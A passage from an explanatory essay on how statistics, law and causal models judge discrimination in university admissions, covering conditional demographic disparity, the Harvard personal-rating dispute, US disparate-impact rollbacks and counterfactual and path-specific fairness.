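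They applied the test to two years of applicants to one popular degree at a selective British university, using only the applicants it interviewed, about a third of the total. The recorded scores were GCSE results, an aptitude test, an essay and the interview. Offer rates were similar for women and men, and for applicants from private and state schools. Neither sex nor type of school made a significant difference to the chance of an offer once the scores were held fixed.

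The threshold test nevertheless found that men faced a higher threshold than women, within both private and state schools. Private-school applicants seemed to face a slightly higher threshold than state-school applicants, but the result became inconclusive when the economists measured each applicant's scores relative to others in the same group. Twice as many men as women were applying, and the economists suggest that selectors may have been trying to equalise success rates or encourage more women to apply.

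The method can show which threshold is higher but not by how much, and it can miss small differences. It also depends on chances estimated from a fitted statistical curve, so a poor fit could create a suspicious pair where none exists. The result for sex held under several changes to the curve.

Intake figures can't replace such a test. Times Higher Education's *Oxbridge state school intake creeps up after years of declines* (2026) reports that 66.5% of Oxford's British entrants in 2025 came from non-fee-paying schools, compared with 66.2% a year earlier and 68.2% in 2021. That share could shift because different people apply, or because applicants do better or worse at school, even if the threshold stays the same.

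Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test ethnicity, but a researcher could use the same method to do so, by looking for minority applicants who had better scores than white applicants to the same course but a lower chance of an offer. Studying a single course would avoid the problem of broad subject areas, but the course would need enough minority applicants for a reliable estimate of their chances.

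## Law: who decides which variables may be held fixed

The researchers who disagreed about British offer rates each chose their own controls. In a discrimination case, a court has to accept or reject the choice of control variables, and its decision can determine which side has to prove what.

Under European and British law, a woman claiming indirect discrimination by the original invented university would first have to show that a neutral rule puts women at a particular disadvantage. The university would then have to justify the rule. A court that compared all the women with all the men would find a 12-point gap, and the university would have to defend medicine's stricter standard. If the court compared only the people who applied to medicine, it would find no gap, so the university would not have to justify anything. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell point out in *Why Fairness Cannot Be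 Automated* that European courts decide case by case whom to include in the comparison, such as all job applicants or only the qualified ones.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues wanted to give European courts a standard set of figures for cases about automated decisions. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, builds on the work of Žliobaitė and colleagues. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants (D) with its share of the accepted applicants (A). If D is larger than A, there is a demographic disparity. The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some set of attributes R, such as the programme they applied to:

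D<sub>R</sub> > A<sub>R</sub>.

At the original invented university, the figures for women are as follows.

| | Share of the rejected | Share of the accepted | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Computer science | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Whole university | 54.3% | 40% | 14.3 points |

To get one figure for several programmes, we average their disparities, weighting each programme by its number of applicants:

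Σ (nᵢ / n) × (Dᵢ − Aᵢ).

The average disparity is zero here. At the university that favours men, the disparity is 11.3 points in medicine and 6.5 in computer science, an average of 8.9. If one ignores programme, it is 26.2 points.

Wachter and colleagues prefer this measure to "negative dominance", a test they find implicit in many European judgments. Under that test, a rule counts as discriminatory only if the protected group makes up more than half of the people it disadvantages and less than half of the people it favours. This worked reasonably well in early cases about sex, where the two groups were about the same size, but it gives minorities little protection. A company with 100 white and 10 Black employees could disadvantage all 10 Black employees and still pass the test by disadvantaging 10 white employees as well. A refusal to hire men with beards would also pass, even though it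 would exclude many Sikhs, because only about 2% of bearded men in Britain are Sikh.

Conditional demographic disparity has a milder form of the same problem. Some algebra shows that

D − A = s(1 − s) × g / (r(1 − r)),

where s is the group's share of the applicants, g is the gap in acceptance rates and r is the overall acceptance rate. Suppose a programme accepts 60% of men and 40% of women. If half the applicants are women, the disparity is 20 points. If only 2% are women, it is 1.6 points, although each woman's chances are exactly as bad as before. The measure still shows which group is worse off, but the difference between the two shares is a poor guide to how much worse off a small group is.

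Acceptance rates don't have this problem, and they are closer to what the European Court of Justice recommended in the judgment that Wachter and colleagues call the "gold standard". The court proposed comparing the proportion of men who could satisfy a rule with the proportion of women who could. An appendix to the article proves that equal shares imply equal rates, but when there is a disparity, the two measures can make its size look quite different.

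### The measure applied to Berkeley

In Berkeley's six largest departments, women made up 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the accepted ones. This is a clear demographic disparity, but it would pass the negative dominance test because women were less than half of the rejected. After averaging within departments, Wachter and colleagues find that women made up 40% of the rejected and 42% of the accepted, a small advantage. (Their table lists 313 accepted men in department B, where the textbook figures imply 353. Correcting this gives 39% and 41%.)

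They dismiss the differences within departments as chance fluctuations. This is wrong for department A, where women's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points higher than men's. If the department had given both sexes the same chance of admission, a difference that large would occur less than once in 10,000 times.

The mistake matters because they recommend reporting the size of a disparity instead of a significance test. They have a good reason, since a company that makes millions of decisions will have statistically significant disparities that are too small to affect anyone's life. But a court also needs to know whether a large difference could be due to chance, and the averages alone don't show that.

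### Why judges should interpret the figure

Wachter and colleagues don't want the measure to settle cases, and they write that it "cannot assess whether illegal disparity has occurred". European law has no fixed limit for an acceptable disparity, which they think is a strength. Whether a disparity is too large depends on the harm, how many people it affects and whether the group has a history of unfair treatment. Someone must also decide which attributes it is reasonable to condition on. If software developers build their own answers into a system, they make political decisions without democratic authority.

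Amazon includes conditional demographic disparity in SageMaker Clarify, its tool for checking machine-learning data and models for bias. The developer using the tool chooses the variable that divides people into groups. This is convenient for an internal check, but Wachter and colleagues wanted courts to make that choice. A bank that redlined a neighbourhood could get a score of zero by choosing neighbourhood as the variable.

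### Objective justification and prediction errors

*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) starts from British law. Apart from statutory exceptions, such as the use of age in pricing financial risk, an organisation cannot justify direct discrimination, however good its motives. It can justify indirect discrimination if the rule that causes it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The aim must correspond to a real need. Courts weigh that need against the harm to the disadvantaged group and consider whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

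Claimants don't have to prove why a rule disadvantages their group. A woman who challenged medicine's stricter standard would therefore not have to explain why so many women want to be doctors. The university might justify its small intake by the number of hospital placements available, but it would have more trouble if it had kept the intake small out of habit.

Sargeant and Magnusson apply these principles to models that predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. If π is a person's true probability of the outcome and π̂ is the model's estimate, the estimation error is

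ε = π̂ − π.

Let x<sub>p</sub> be the protected attribute and x<sub>l</sub> the legitimate variables. Conditional estimation parity requires

E[ε | x<sub>p</sub>, x<sub>l</sub>] = E[ε | x<sub>l</sub>].

The model's average error must be the same for every group among people with the same legitimate variables. The conditional estimation disparity is the absolute difference between two groups' average errors among such people, and Sargeant and Magnusson want developers to minimise it.

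Suppose a university uses a model to predict who will complete a medical degree. Among applicants with the same grades, 80% of the women and 70% of the men would complete it. A model that predicts 75% for all of them satisfies conditional parity, but it underestimates the women's completion rate by five percentage points and overestimates the men's by the same amount. Predicting 80% for the women and 70% for the men would be accurate on average for each group but would violate conditional parity. If women and men with the same grades were equally likely to finish, the same predictions could satisfy conditional parity and be accurate for both groups.

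The university couldn't safely correct the model by adding applicants' sex, because rejecting a man it would have admitted if he were a woman is direct discrimination. It would instead need to find legitimate variables that account for the difference. Sargeant and Magnusson think that a model may use a protected attribute if this improves accuracy without leading to less favourable treatment, but they note that no British legal guidance addresses this.

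A larger difficulty is that nobody observes the true probabilities. The problem is worse in admissions, because a university can only learn whether the applicants it admits complete the degree.

### Variables correlated with a protected attribute

Sargeant and Magnusson judge whether a variable is legitimate by asking if it would belong in the true process that produces the outcome. Correlation with a protected attribute is not enough to rule a variable out, since nearly every variable has some. Hair length correlates with gender but has no plausible effect on whether someone repays a loan, so it is not legitimate in lending. A zip code is legitimate in flood insurance because it carries information about the land. In university admissions, they argue, a zip code has no bearing on merit and probably stands in for race or social class.

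Even a relevant variable may be hard to justify if another predicts the outcome equally well and correlates less with the protected attribute. If a variable corresponds exactly to a protected attribute, as pregnancy does to being female, using it can count as direct discrimination.

By this reasoning, programme choice is a legitimate variable in a model that predicts who will complete their course, since some courses are harder than others. But the number of places in medicine would still need a separate justification.

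Sargeant and Magnusson illustrate their approach with a Finnish case in which a bank refused a man credit for online purchases. The bank's scoring system used gender, first language, age and place of residence, but not income or financial circumstances. Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal agreed that assessing creditworthiness was a legitimate aim but found the bank's method disproportionate. The bank had no evidence that living in a particular area showed anything about an individual's ability to repay, and the man would have got the credit if he had been a woman. The tribunal prohibited the practice and imposed a conditional fine to enforce its order.

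The treatment of gender in this case exposes a weakness in the framework. Sargeant and Magnusson say the tribunal considered gender to be outside the true process because the law forbids insurers and lenders to use it. But the ban doesn't settle whether gender predicts repayment, which is a factual question. They suggest that courts can "operate as an oracle" when judging which differences are real. If a court's ruling determines the true probabilities, however, conditional estimation parity is no longer an independent check. It would be clearer to say that some accurate predictors are unlawful.

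### Harvard's personal rating

The most prominent American dispute about control variables concerned a score that Harvard itself produced. Students for Fair Admissions, an organisation that opposes affirmative action, sued Harvard for discriminating against Asian American applicants. As Kohler-Hausmann (2020) describes in *What's the Point of Parity?*, the evidence was almost entirely statistical. The economists Peter Arcidiacono and David Card both analysed Harvard's data, Arcidiacono for the plaintiffs and Card for Harvard.

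Harvard's admissions staff gave each applicant a personal rating for qualities such as integrity, courage and kindness. The table, from Arcidiacono's analysis, shows the share of each group that received one of the top ratings. It leaves out recruited athletes, children of alumni and some other applicants with unusually high admission rates.

| Academic record | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian American |
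|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest tenth | 8.1% | 9.5% | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| Fifth tenth from the bottom | 20.4% | 33.9% | 25.6% | 15.7% |
| Strongest tenth | 29.6% | 47.0% | 34.2% | 22.2% |
| All applicants | 21.3% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 17.7% |

This is another case of Simpson's paradox. In each of the ten academic groups, Black applicants were more likely than white applicants to get a top rating, but they were less likely to get one overall. This is because high ratings were more common among people with strong academic records, and a smaller share of Black applicants had such records. Asian American applicants had fewer top ratings than white applicants overall and in nine of the ten groups.

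Card controlled for the personal rating and found no statistically significant disadvantage for Asian American applicants compared with white applicants. Arcidiacono left it out, arguing that race had influenced the rating, and found a substantial disadvantage. He estimated that an Asian American man with a 25% chance of admission would have had a 36% chance if he had been white and otherwise the same.

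A simplified example shows how one control can make this difference. Suppose that, among applicants with the strongest academic records, Harvard admitted 40% of those with a top personal rating and 10% of the rest, whatever their race. With the ratings in the table, it would admit 18.9% of the white applicants and 16.7% of the Asian American ones. This 2.2-point gap falls to zero if we hold the personal rating constant.

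The right answer depends on whether the ratings were fair. If Asian American applicants really had weaker references and essays, leaving out the rating would make a legitimate difference look like discrimination, but if the staff underrated them, including the rating would hide discrimination. No one can tell from the admissions decisions alone which happened.

The trial judge, Allison Burroughs, ruled in 2019 that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian American applicants, and upheld its practices. Kohler-Hausmann writes that Burroughs apparently favoured the findings of Harvard's expert.

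### An applicant's choice and a university's judgement

An applicant chooses a programme before the admissions committee sees the form, so a biased committee can't change that choice. But a personal rating comes from staff who help make the decision, so holding it constant can hide the bias the measure is meant to detect.

Suppose the university that favours men recorded its bonus for men and its penalty for women as a character rating. Women and men with the same total score would then always get the same decision, so the university would satisfy conditional parity, and its whole bias against women would count as a difference in character.

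A rating therefore has to be tested separately, among applicants with similar essays, references and interviews. The plaintiffs tried to show that Asian American applicants received lower ratings than comparable applicants. Card replied that their models predicted the ratings poorly and left out much of what the staff had considered. Alumni interviewers had also not seen the full file, so their more limited ratings were an imperfect comparison. These objections are reasonable, but they don't show that the staff's ratings were unbiased.

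Programme choice depends partly on the university, which sets each programme's places and standards. Conditioning on the applicant's choice is easier to defend than conditioning on the university's allocation of places.

### Kohler-Hausmann's objection to conditional parity

Both experts largely accepted that discrimination means that applicants of different races with the same credentials have different chances of admission. They disagreed about which credentials to include. Kohler-Hausmann rejects this definition, at least for race in American admissions.

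Conditional parity treats every racial comparison the same way. Among applicants with the strongest academic records, white applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Asian American applicants to get a top personal rating. Black applicants were 1.6 times as likely as white applicants to get one. A court that found discrimination in the first comparison because conditional parity failed would also have to find it in the second, so it couldn't protect Asian American applicants from worse treatment than white applicants while also allowing affirmative action for Black and Hispanic applicants.

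Kohler-Hausmann also argues that conditional parity is incompatible with deliberately increasing diversity when groups have unequal credentials. If Harvard admitted only applicants in the top academic tenth, she estimates that about 6% of the class would come from disadvantaged backgrounds. To admit even one more disadvantaged student, Harvard would have to choose someone from a lower tenth, where better-off applicants would have no chance of admission. Admitting that student would violate conditional parity, even though the purpose would be to reduce the advantage that money already gives.

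For Kohler-Hausmann, race in the United States is partly a matter of unequal access to good schools and other resources. In a simplified pool based on Harvard's data, a class drawn only from the strongest academic tenth would be 51% Asian American and less than 1% Black. The actual figures were about 25% and 16%. She contrasts race with a preference for mayonnaise, which might correlate with academic results but would give nobody a reason to change the admissions policy. The law scrutinises racial classifications closely because of the history of racial inequality, so she thinks courts shouldn't ignore this inequality when they define equal treatment.

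The argument is strongest against comparisons based only on academic records. If Harvard counted overcoming hardship as a credential regardless of race, it could admit more Black students and still treat applicants with the same grades and hardship alike. Kohler-Hausmann's arithmetic takes the list of credentials as given, but much of the dispute is about what belongs on that list. She doesn't propose a definition to replace conditional parity, and she says her argument leaves open what equal protection requires in college admissions, so a judge who accepted it would still need a rule for deciding the case.

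### American law since the Harvard ruling

The Supreme Court overturned the result in 2023. Fagan (2025) explains in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* that the court objected to race-based admissions programmes that lack measurable goals and an end point and involve racial stereotypes. A university may still consider how race has affected an applicant's life, for example by giving credit for courage in overcoming discrimination. The ruling concerned Harvard's open use of race, so it didn't resolve the experts' disagreement about the personal rating.

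Universities may also use variables that correlate with race, such as family income or the ability to speak several languages, but not to exclude a racial group. It is less clear whether they may choose neutral variables to increase diversity. Fagan proposes that if two methods predict academic performance equally well, the university should use the one whose variables stand in for race the least. This test would give courts something to measure, but they would still have to decide what the university is allowed to predict.

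American policy on disparate impact, the counterpart of indirect discrimination, has changed more sharply. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*, President Trump signed an order in April 2025 opposing disparate impact rules and asking federal agencies not to enforce them. Several agencies have since changed their regulations, in addition to the lending regulator mentioned earlier:

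- The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding part of its rules, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports.
- In July, the Education Department removed disparate impact provisions from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars discrimination based on race or national origin. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, writes that the department will now treat a policy that harms one group more as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.
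- The health department has made a similar change to its Title VI rules, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).
- The federal agency for employment discrimination has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines on hiring practices that unintentionally discriminate, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

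Disparate impact still applies in employment law after these changes, because Congress wrote it into statute in 1991 and agencies can't repeal a statute by withdrawing guidelines. But the Education Department's change leaves little of it in university admissions. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI, so enforcement depended on federal agencies.

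Suppose the two groups at the invented university were Black and white applicants instead of women and men. A European court could require the university to justify medicine's stricter standard. The Education Department would now act on the standard only if it had evidence that the university intended to discriminate. Control variables would still matter, because one way to show intent is to show that a university treated similar applicants of different races differently.

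### What the new federal data record

The federal government has also begun to collect much more information about admissions. A presidential memorandum in August 2025 led to the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement, or ACTS, which opened that December. The survey covers about 2,200 selective four-year institutions, and the government originally asked them for seven academic years of data, according to NACAC (2026), an association of college admissions counsellors.

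Under the official instructions in the National Center for Education Statistics' *Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS) 2024-25 through 2026-27* (2025), ACTS divides undergraduate applicants by race, sex, family income, school grades and test scores, but not by programme. For graduate applicants, it adds the type of degree and ten broad fields of study.

Omitting programme choice from the undergraduate data makes no difference at a college that admits students without assigning them to a subject. But where engineering or nursing has a separate admission standard, the data can't show whether programme choice explains a gap. The graduate categories are better but still coarse, because one of the ten fields covers all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The data therefore can't separate a competitive computer science programme from a less competitive physics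 programme. Boliver's 23 subject areas caused a similar problem in Britain, and ACTS has fewer than half as many.

The figures are also incomplete. *Institutions Outline Challenges Collecting ACTS Data* (Alonso, 2026) describes a survey of 596 institutions, of which only 17% had all the undergraduate data that ACTS required and 15% had all the graduate data. Unclear definitions made the work harder for 87% of them. In April 2026, a federal judge excused public institutions in 17 states from ACTS and then extended the relief to 178 more colleges, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Colleges Excused From Federal Admissions Diversity Survey* (2026). The law firm Ogletree Deakins noted that ACTS still applied to colleges outside the case. Any national comparison would therefore leave out many institutions, and they may differ from the ones that remain.

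Even complete ACTS data couldn't settle a dispute like the one over Harvard's personal rating, because the survey doesn't collect essays, references or staff ratings of applicants. The Justice Department sued Harvard for its admissions records in February 2026. Rahman (2026), in *Trump suffers another legal setback in escalating Harvard battle*, reports that a judge dismissed the suit in November because the department had not completed the required steps before suing. The department can refile the suit, and the judge did not decide whether Harvard had discriminated or might eventually have to hand over data on individual applicants.

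## Causal models: programme choice as a permitted or forbidden route

Conditional parity and the belift ratio both start from a list of variables to hold fixed or leave out. Causal methods start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their possible effects. Researchers use the graph to trace the routes by which a person's sex can affect the admission decision, then judge each route separately.

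Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, draw such a graph for a college. A direct arrow from sex to admission represents a committee that treats two applicants differently because of their sex, although they have the same qualifications and chose the same department. A second route runs from sex to department, because women apply more often to some departments, and then from department to admission, because some departments accept fewer of their applicants. Qualifications also affect admission, but sex does not affect qualifications in this graph.

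Chiappa and Isaac consider the direct route certainly unfair. The route through department could be fair or unfair, and most proposals in this literature differ in how they treat it.

The direction of the causal arrows matters. In another of their examples, a person's education influences both their religious beliefs and their chance of being hired. An employer who looks only at education will hire different proportions of each religious group. Chiappa and Isaac see no problem with this, because nobody's religion has affected the decision. The belift procedure would delete education, because it treats causes and effects of the protected attribute alike.

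### Direct and indirect effects

The direct effect of sex is how much women's acceptance rate would change if the university treated them as it treats men, but they still chose the programmes they choose now. The indirect effect is how much it would change if women chose programmes in the same proportions as men, but the university still treated them as women.

Write R(s, c) for the acceptance rate when the university treats applicants as members of sex s and they choose programmes as members of sex c do. Then

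direct effect = R(m, f) − R(f, f)

indirect effect = R(f, m) − R(f, f).

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) defines both effects in this way, in more general notation. If there is no hidden common cause, we can calculate each rate from an ordinary admissions table:

R(s, c) = Σ P(z|c) × P(+|z, s),

where the sum runs over the programmes z. At the biased university, this gives four rates:

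- women's choices, women's treatment: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 35% = 19%
- women's choices, men's treatment: 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% = 29%
- men's choices, women's treatment: 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 35% = 31%
- men's choices, men's treatment: 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 45% = 41%

The direct effect is 29 − 19 = 10 points and the indirect effect is 31 − 19 = 12 points. Together they make up the overall gap of 22 points.

The two effects don't always add up so neatly. In the earlier variation where computer science accepts 40% of each sex, the direct effect is 8 points and the indirect effect is 15, but the overall gap is only 17. This happens because moving from medicine to computer science raises a woman's chance by 25 points and a man's by only 15. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, keep the sum exact by measuring the indirect effect under men's treatment instead, as R(m, m) − R(m, f).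 This comes to 9 points, and 8 + 9 = 17. (They take the difference the other way round, so their formula has a minus sign in front of the indirect effect.)

Starting from the women's position rather than the men's is arbitrary, so Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two directions. The direct effect is then 5 points and the indirect effect 12. These equal the unexplained and explained parts that Žliobaitė and colleagues get with midpoint reference rates. The two methods always agree when the graph contains only sex, programme and admission, so the causal model adds an interpretation without changing the arithmetic.

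That interpretation is a stronger claim, and it requires that no unrecorded factor influences any two of the three variables. In the earlier example with preparation in mathematics, the formula gives a direct effect of zero, but the true direct effect is 2 points, because computer science would have accepted 100 of its 200 women instead of 80 if it had treated them as it treated men. Kruskal raised this kind of objection to the Berkeley analysis, and Bhadane and colleagues tried to do without the assumption in their 2025 test. *Causal Humility* (2026) argues more generally that causal explanations of a disparity depend more on having the right model than statistical comparisons do.

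### One applicant and two routes

The averages also don't show how the routes combine for individuals. One example is a woman who applied to medicine at the biased university but would have applied to computer science if she had been a man. The table shows whether she would get in under each combination, based on the simulation's adjustments to test scores.

| Raw score | Woman, medicine | Man, medicine | Woman, computer science | Man, computer science |
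|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56–65 | no | no | no | yes |
| 66–75 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 76–85 | no | yes | yes | yes |

With a score of 80, either change would have got her in. With 70, only the change of programme would have helped, and with 60 she would have needed both. The 10 points and the 12 points therefore don't divide the rejected women into victims of bias and women who happened to choose a harder programme. Some belong to both groups, and others lost their places only because the two disadvantages combined.

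### Forbidding every route

Kusner, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2017) proposed the strictest rule in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Given everything known about a woman, her chance of a good decision must be the same as if she had been a man, with all the effects that would have had, including on her choice of programme.

The original invented university breaks this rule, because a woman who applies to medicine but would have applied to computer science as a man has a 20% chance of admission instead of 40%. The university could comply by giving both programmes the same acceptance rate, which the belift ratio also requires. It could also keep different rates and favour women within programmes, but this would break conditional parity.

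A university can equalise overall admission rates without being counterfactually fair. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university where barriers in early schooling have lowered girls' exam scores. The university could equalise the rates by admitting only women who had faced few barriers. Counterfactual fairness would also protect the women who had faced more, because it compares each woman's outcome with the one she would have had as a man.

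Kusner and colleagues also describe a path-dependent version, which Bhadane and colleagues apply to Berkeley. This version keeps the department each applicant actually chose and changes only their sex. Because it forbids only the direct route from sex to admission, the original invented university satisfies it.

### Permitting some routes

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla, Parascandolo and colleagues, 2017) lets the analyst choose "resolving variables", which sex influences in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. Any route from sex to the decision is suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable. If programme is a resolving variable, the original invented university has no suspect route, while the biased university still has the direct route from sex to the decision.

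Treating a variable as resolving permits all influence that passes through it, which can be too lenient. Suppose some women chose medicine freely and others chose it because their schools didn't let girls take computing. Both routes pass through programme, so treating programme as resolving permits both. Silvia Chiappa's path-specific counterfactual fairness, also from 2019, is more flexible. The analyst labels whole routes or single arrows as fair or unfair, and the method removes the influence along the unfair ones.

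Chiappa and Isaac explain that if only the direct route is unfair, the corrected model predicts a woman's outcome from her own qualifications and department but treats her as a man in the last step. At the biased university, a woman who applied to medicine gets the men's rate of 25% instead of 15%. The average for women rises to 29%, and the remaining 12-point gap with men comes from the permitted route.

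If the arrow from sex to programme is unfair as well, the method must also correct the programme. For a numerical variable, Chiappa and Isaac subtract the part that is due to sex. Programme is not a number, so one has to estimate what each woman would have chosen as a man. Suppose that all the men who chose medicine would also have chosen it as women. Since 80% of women and 20% of men choose medicine, a quarter of the women there would still have chosen it as men and the rest would have chosen computer science. The corrected chance for a woman in medicine is

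0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 45% = 40%.

Women who apply to computer science now have a 45% chance of admission, and the average for all women is 41%, the same as for men. But a man who applies to medicine still has a 25% chance, 15 points lower than a woman who applies to medicine.

Each woman's correction also depends on a guess about which programme she would have chosen as a man. If that choice were unrelated to her actual one, every woman's corrected chance of admission would be 41%, whichever programme she applied to. The average corrected chance is the same under either assumption, and no data can show which is right, because nobody chooses a programme as both a woman and a man. Both corrections also take the men's treatment as the standard, so the university, which has only 600 places, would have to admit 700 people with the milder correction and 820 with the stricter one.

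### Business necessity

Plečko and Bareinboim take their categories from American law. They link disparate treatment, roughly direct discrimination, to the direct effect, and disparate impact to the indirect effect and to associations that arise from common causes. Business necessity, the legal defence that a practice serves a real need despite its unequal results, becomes in their method a set of exempt variables that the analyst has to supply.

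The analyst first checks for a direct effect of sex on the outcome, which no exemption can excuse. The analyst then checks for an indirect effect, unless the mediators are exempt, and finally for associations through common causes, unless those are exempt. Plečko and Bareinboim describe the result as a spectrum. It runs from counting only the direct effect against the university, when everything is exempt, to requiring that sex have no connection with the outcome, when nothing is exempt.

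Their main example is a simplified Berkeley. Half of the women and 70% of the men apply to the sciences, which accept 80% of applicants. The rest apply to the arts and humanities, which accept 10%. Sex plays no part in either decision, so the gap between the university's acceptance rates of 45% for women and 59% for men is entirely indirect. A group of applicants then sues, and its "evil" data scientists propose a rival model in which department makes no difference and the university accepts 24% of men and 10% of women, which makes the same 14-point gap entirely direct.

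The overall gap, the only figure taken from the real data, does not show which of these models is correct. Admission rates within departments would show this if there were no hidden common cause, because women and men have equal rates in the original model and rates 14 points apart in the rival one. A court that accepted the original model would still have to decide whether department was exempt. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest in a footnote that society may be to blame for discouraging women from some departments while the university is not.

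Because the overall gap mixes the routes together, forcing it to zero doesn't make each route fair. If the original invented university equalised its overall rates by favouring women within each programme, a direct effect of −12 points would cancel an indirect effect of +12. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that, for linear models with randomly chosen coefficients, training the most accurate model that has no overall gap almost never removes all the separate effects. They also tested three existing methods on data about reoffending in Florida. All three greatly reduced the overall gap between racial groups but did not necessarily remove the separate effects.

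Separate measurements are also useful for following a university over time. Plečko and Bareinboim simulate admissions from 2010 to 2020 with a bias in favour of men that shrinks by a fifth each year, so about 11% of it remains after ten years. Meanwhile applicants drift away from departments that are hard to enter, and the sciences lose some of their advantage as more people apply. The overall gap would show that something had improved but not whether the committees or the applicants had changed. (As printed, the equations make department depend on a hidden factor that it shares with sex, and not on sex itself. This is probably a slip, since it would break the method's own assumption.)

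### What an exemption covers

The choice of exemptions can determine whether an analysis finds evidence of disparate impact. In Plečko and Bareinboim's analysis of US government employees, men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. They estimate a direct effect of $9,980 and an indirect effect of $5,126 through the mediators family status, education and work. The analyst exempts age, race and nationality but none of the mediators, so the $5,126 counts as evidence of disparate impact. If the analyst had exempted the mediators, it would not have counted. The basic version of the method also treats all the mediators as one block, so an analyst could not exempt education without also exempting marital status.

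*PopResume* (2026), which evaluates AI models that screen job applications, divides the mediators into job-relevant qualifications and stand-ins for group membership, and measures the effect through each. The two kinds can influence each other, so the result depends on which is changed first, and the method averages over both orders. This works only if each variable belongs to just one kind. Programme choice would be hard to classify because it can be relevant to admission and also reveal an applicant's sex.

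In *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026) permit a route with several steps if it contains at least one exempt variable. In their example, a language model writes fictional profiles of job applicants, and the analyst exempts education. Sex may then affect salary through education, or through education and then employment, but not through employment alone.

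They also state a sufficient condition for measuring the permitted effects. If a variable is exempt, every cause of it that sex influences must be exempt too. Suppose sex influences school subjects, and school subjects influence both programme choice and admission. To exempt programme under this condition, the university must also exempt school subjects. This excuses any disadvantage that school subjects cause women within a programme, which the university may never have meant to defend. Okanović and colleagues note that stronger assumptions can sometimes replace the condition.

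They tested their method with four language models, on survey data and on an artificial population whose true effects they knew. When they removed every effect, the remaining gaps were statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. When they exempted education in the artificial population, a larger salary gap remained, as it should. These results are good evidence that the method works as the analyst specifies, but they don't show whether exempting education was justified.

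Exempting programme choice should not let a university widen the gap that arises through it. To prevent this, Plečko and Bareinboim require a forbidden effect to be zero in a model's predictions and a permitted effect to be the same size as in the real outcome. The decision tree that Žliobaitė and colleagues trained without applicants' sex would fail this rule. The direct effect of sex on its predictions is zero, but the indirect effect is 18 points, compared with 12 in the decisions it learned from. However, the rule uses those 12 points as its benchmark, and they may be unfair too.

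### When the university sets the places unfairly

Chiappa and Isaac give a case in which the college makes the programme route unfair. If it lowered the admission rates of departments that women choose more often, the arrow from department to admission would itself be unfair.

Suppose the original invented university once had 300 places in each programme. Each programme received 1,000 applications and accepted 30%, so 300 women and 300 men got in. The university then moves 100 places from medicine to computer science because most of the applicants to medicine are women. Medicine now accepts 20% of its applicants and computer science 40%, without regard to sex. In medicine, women lose 80 places and men lose 20. In computer science, women gain 20 and men gain 80. Overall, women lose 60 places and men gain 60.

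As with redlining, conditional parity still holds, so it cannot detect this decision. The direct effect is also zero, because if one woman had written "male" on her form, medicine would still have had 200 places and she would still have had a 20% chance of admission. The decision was aimed at women, but 20 men also lost places in medicine because of it.

The graph also misses the problem if its variables describe only individual applicants. It needs a variable for each programme's share of women applicants, with an arrow from that share to the number of places. The question is then whether medicine would have had 300 places if most of its applicants had been men. An admissions table can't show this, but minutes of meetings, the timing of the cut, or a comparison of many programmes with similar costs and numbers of applicants might. The lower acceptance rates in Berkeley's departments with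 many women applicants are weak evidence of intent, because they have other possible explanations.

None of the proposals can by itself establish the university's motive. The 12-point gap violates counterfactual fairness whether the university moved the places to disadvantage women or because the local hospital could train only 200 students. If programme is a resolving or exempt variable, the gap is permitted in both cases. Under path-specific fairness, the analyst can classify the arrow from programme to admission as unfair, but Chiappa and Isaac acknowledge that the data alone may not show whether an arrow is fair. It would therefore be better to ask for a business reason for the number of places than for the use of programme in general. The hospital's limit would be such a reason. Without one, the obvious remedy is to move the 100 places back, which requires no adjustment to anyone's application.

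### Do causal definitions produce worse admissions?

Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, argue that universities should be wary of designing policies around causal definitions of fairness. They imagine people who care about academic preparation, diversity or both, and who disagree only about how much weight each deserves. They prove that, for almost every possible population of applicants, if a policy satisfies one of several causal definitions, such as counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness, the university could adopt another policy that all these people would prefer.

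A simulation of college admissions illustrates this. Applicants' race affects their educational opportunities, which affect their preparation and test scores, and there are fewer places than applicants. Other policies would have admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and also produced more graduates than the policies that satisfied the causal definitions.

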